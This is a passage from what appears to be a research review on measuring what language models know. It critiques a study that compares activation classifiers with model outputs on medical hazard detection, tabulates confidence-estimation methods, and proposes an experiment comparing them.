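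In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazardous. The model's written responses flagged 65 of the hazardous cases (45.1%), but a classifier trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%.

The paper subtracts one figure from the other and reports a gap of 53 percentage points, but they are different measures. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that the model caught, while the AUROC measures how well the classifier ranks hazardous cases above harmless ones. The published counts allow a fairer comparison:

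| Measure | Classifier | Model's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Cases classified correctly | 385 of 400 (96%) | 281 of 400 (70%) |
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.65, treating each response as a yes or no |

The gap in accuracy is 26 points, partly because the scoring program searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the share of hazards caught rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

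The classifier's score also overstates what the model knows. Its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer the researchers tested, where the model has done little processing, so the classifier could probably detect many hazards from the choice of words alone. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients. A classifier that only recognised who wrote each case would get 80% of the cases right. The classifier also learned from the physicians' labels what they counted as a hazard, including privacy problems and missed prescriptions, while the model had only a general instruction.

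Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model by changing its activations. Their best method fixed 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had detected. The information the classifier used was therefore hard to turn into better responses, either because the model couldn't easily use it or because the classifier relied on features that don't affect the model's decisions.

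The study gives reason for caution when interpreting failures on output-based tests. A model that misses a hazard may still have information about it in its activations, as Gekhman and colleagues found for facts that models almost never produced. An explanation-based test would not reveal this, because it would record agreement if the model left a warning sign out of its explanation and later overlooked it in a patient. But if a classifier can detect the information in the activations, that doesn't prove the model knows it in a useful sense. Someone who depends on the model needs to know what advice it will give, and only its outputs show that.

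### The methods side by side

In this table, a firmly held false belief is an error that the model repeats in its explanations and answers, however the evaluator words the question:

| Method | What gets a score | Labels needed | Access needed | Model calls | Catches a firmly held false belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | An answer | None, though examples help | Word probabilities | 2 | Rarely |
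| P(IK) | A question | Many graded answers | Model internals | 1 after training | Only if it resembles errors in the training data |
| Stated confidence | An answer | None | Chat | 1 | Rarely |
| Agreement among samples | An answer | None | Chat | 1 per sample | No |
| Activation classifier | An answer or case | 50 to several hundred | Model internals | 1 after training | Sometimes, if the labels cover similar errors |
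| Cycles of Thought | An answer | None | Word probabilities | 15 with five explanations | No |
| Checking explanations against a source | An answer | 32 to 128 graded answers | Word probabilities | 1 after training | Yes, if the source contradicts the explanation |
| Explain-Query-Test | A topic | None | Chat | 41 for five questions and their rewordings | No |
| Defining a concept, then using it | A concept | Outside key or graders | Chat | 1 for the definition and 1 per task | Yes |

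Only methods that use information from outside the model can reliably catch such beliefs. Among the other methods, asking the model to state its confidence takes the least computation, while sampling takes more but ranked answers better in the tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An explanation-based test has one practical advantage over methods that produce only a number. When it finds a contradiction, the evaluator can see which rule the model stated and where the model departed from that rule.

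None of these studies compares confidence estimates directly with explain-then-quiz tests. Becker and Soatto come closest, but their comparison covers only other confidence estimates.

A suitable experiment could use 50 topics, each with 20 expert-written multiple-choice questions that have one right option. The model under test would write ten explanations of each topic in separate conversations. For each question, a different model would record which option each explanation implies, if any, without seeing the answer key. In fresh conversations, the model under test would answer the questions, state its confidence, judge whether its answers are true, and answer each question ten more times. The explanation-based confidence in an answer would be the share of explanations that imply it, so each answer would have its own score instead of one score for the whole topic.

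The evaluator would set aside some topics to calibrate all the methods in the same way and compare them on the rest, using AUROC within topics and the Brier score. The number of model calls should be about equal, since ten explanations might beat one stated figure merely because they use more computation. To find out whether explanations add anything, the evaluator could fit

log-odds of a right answer = β₀ + β₁ × stated confidence + β₂ × sample agreement + β₃ × explanation agreement

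If β₃ is close to 0, the explanations add no useful information to the methods that need less computation. Errors that the model repeats in all its samples deserve a separate analysis, because a new method would be most useful there. A model that is right 85% of the time would answer 150 of the 1,000 questions wrong, which is enough to measure an overall AUROC of about 0.75 with a standard error of roughly 0.02, or somewhat more if errors cluster by topic.
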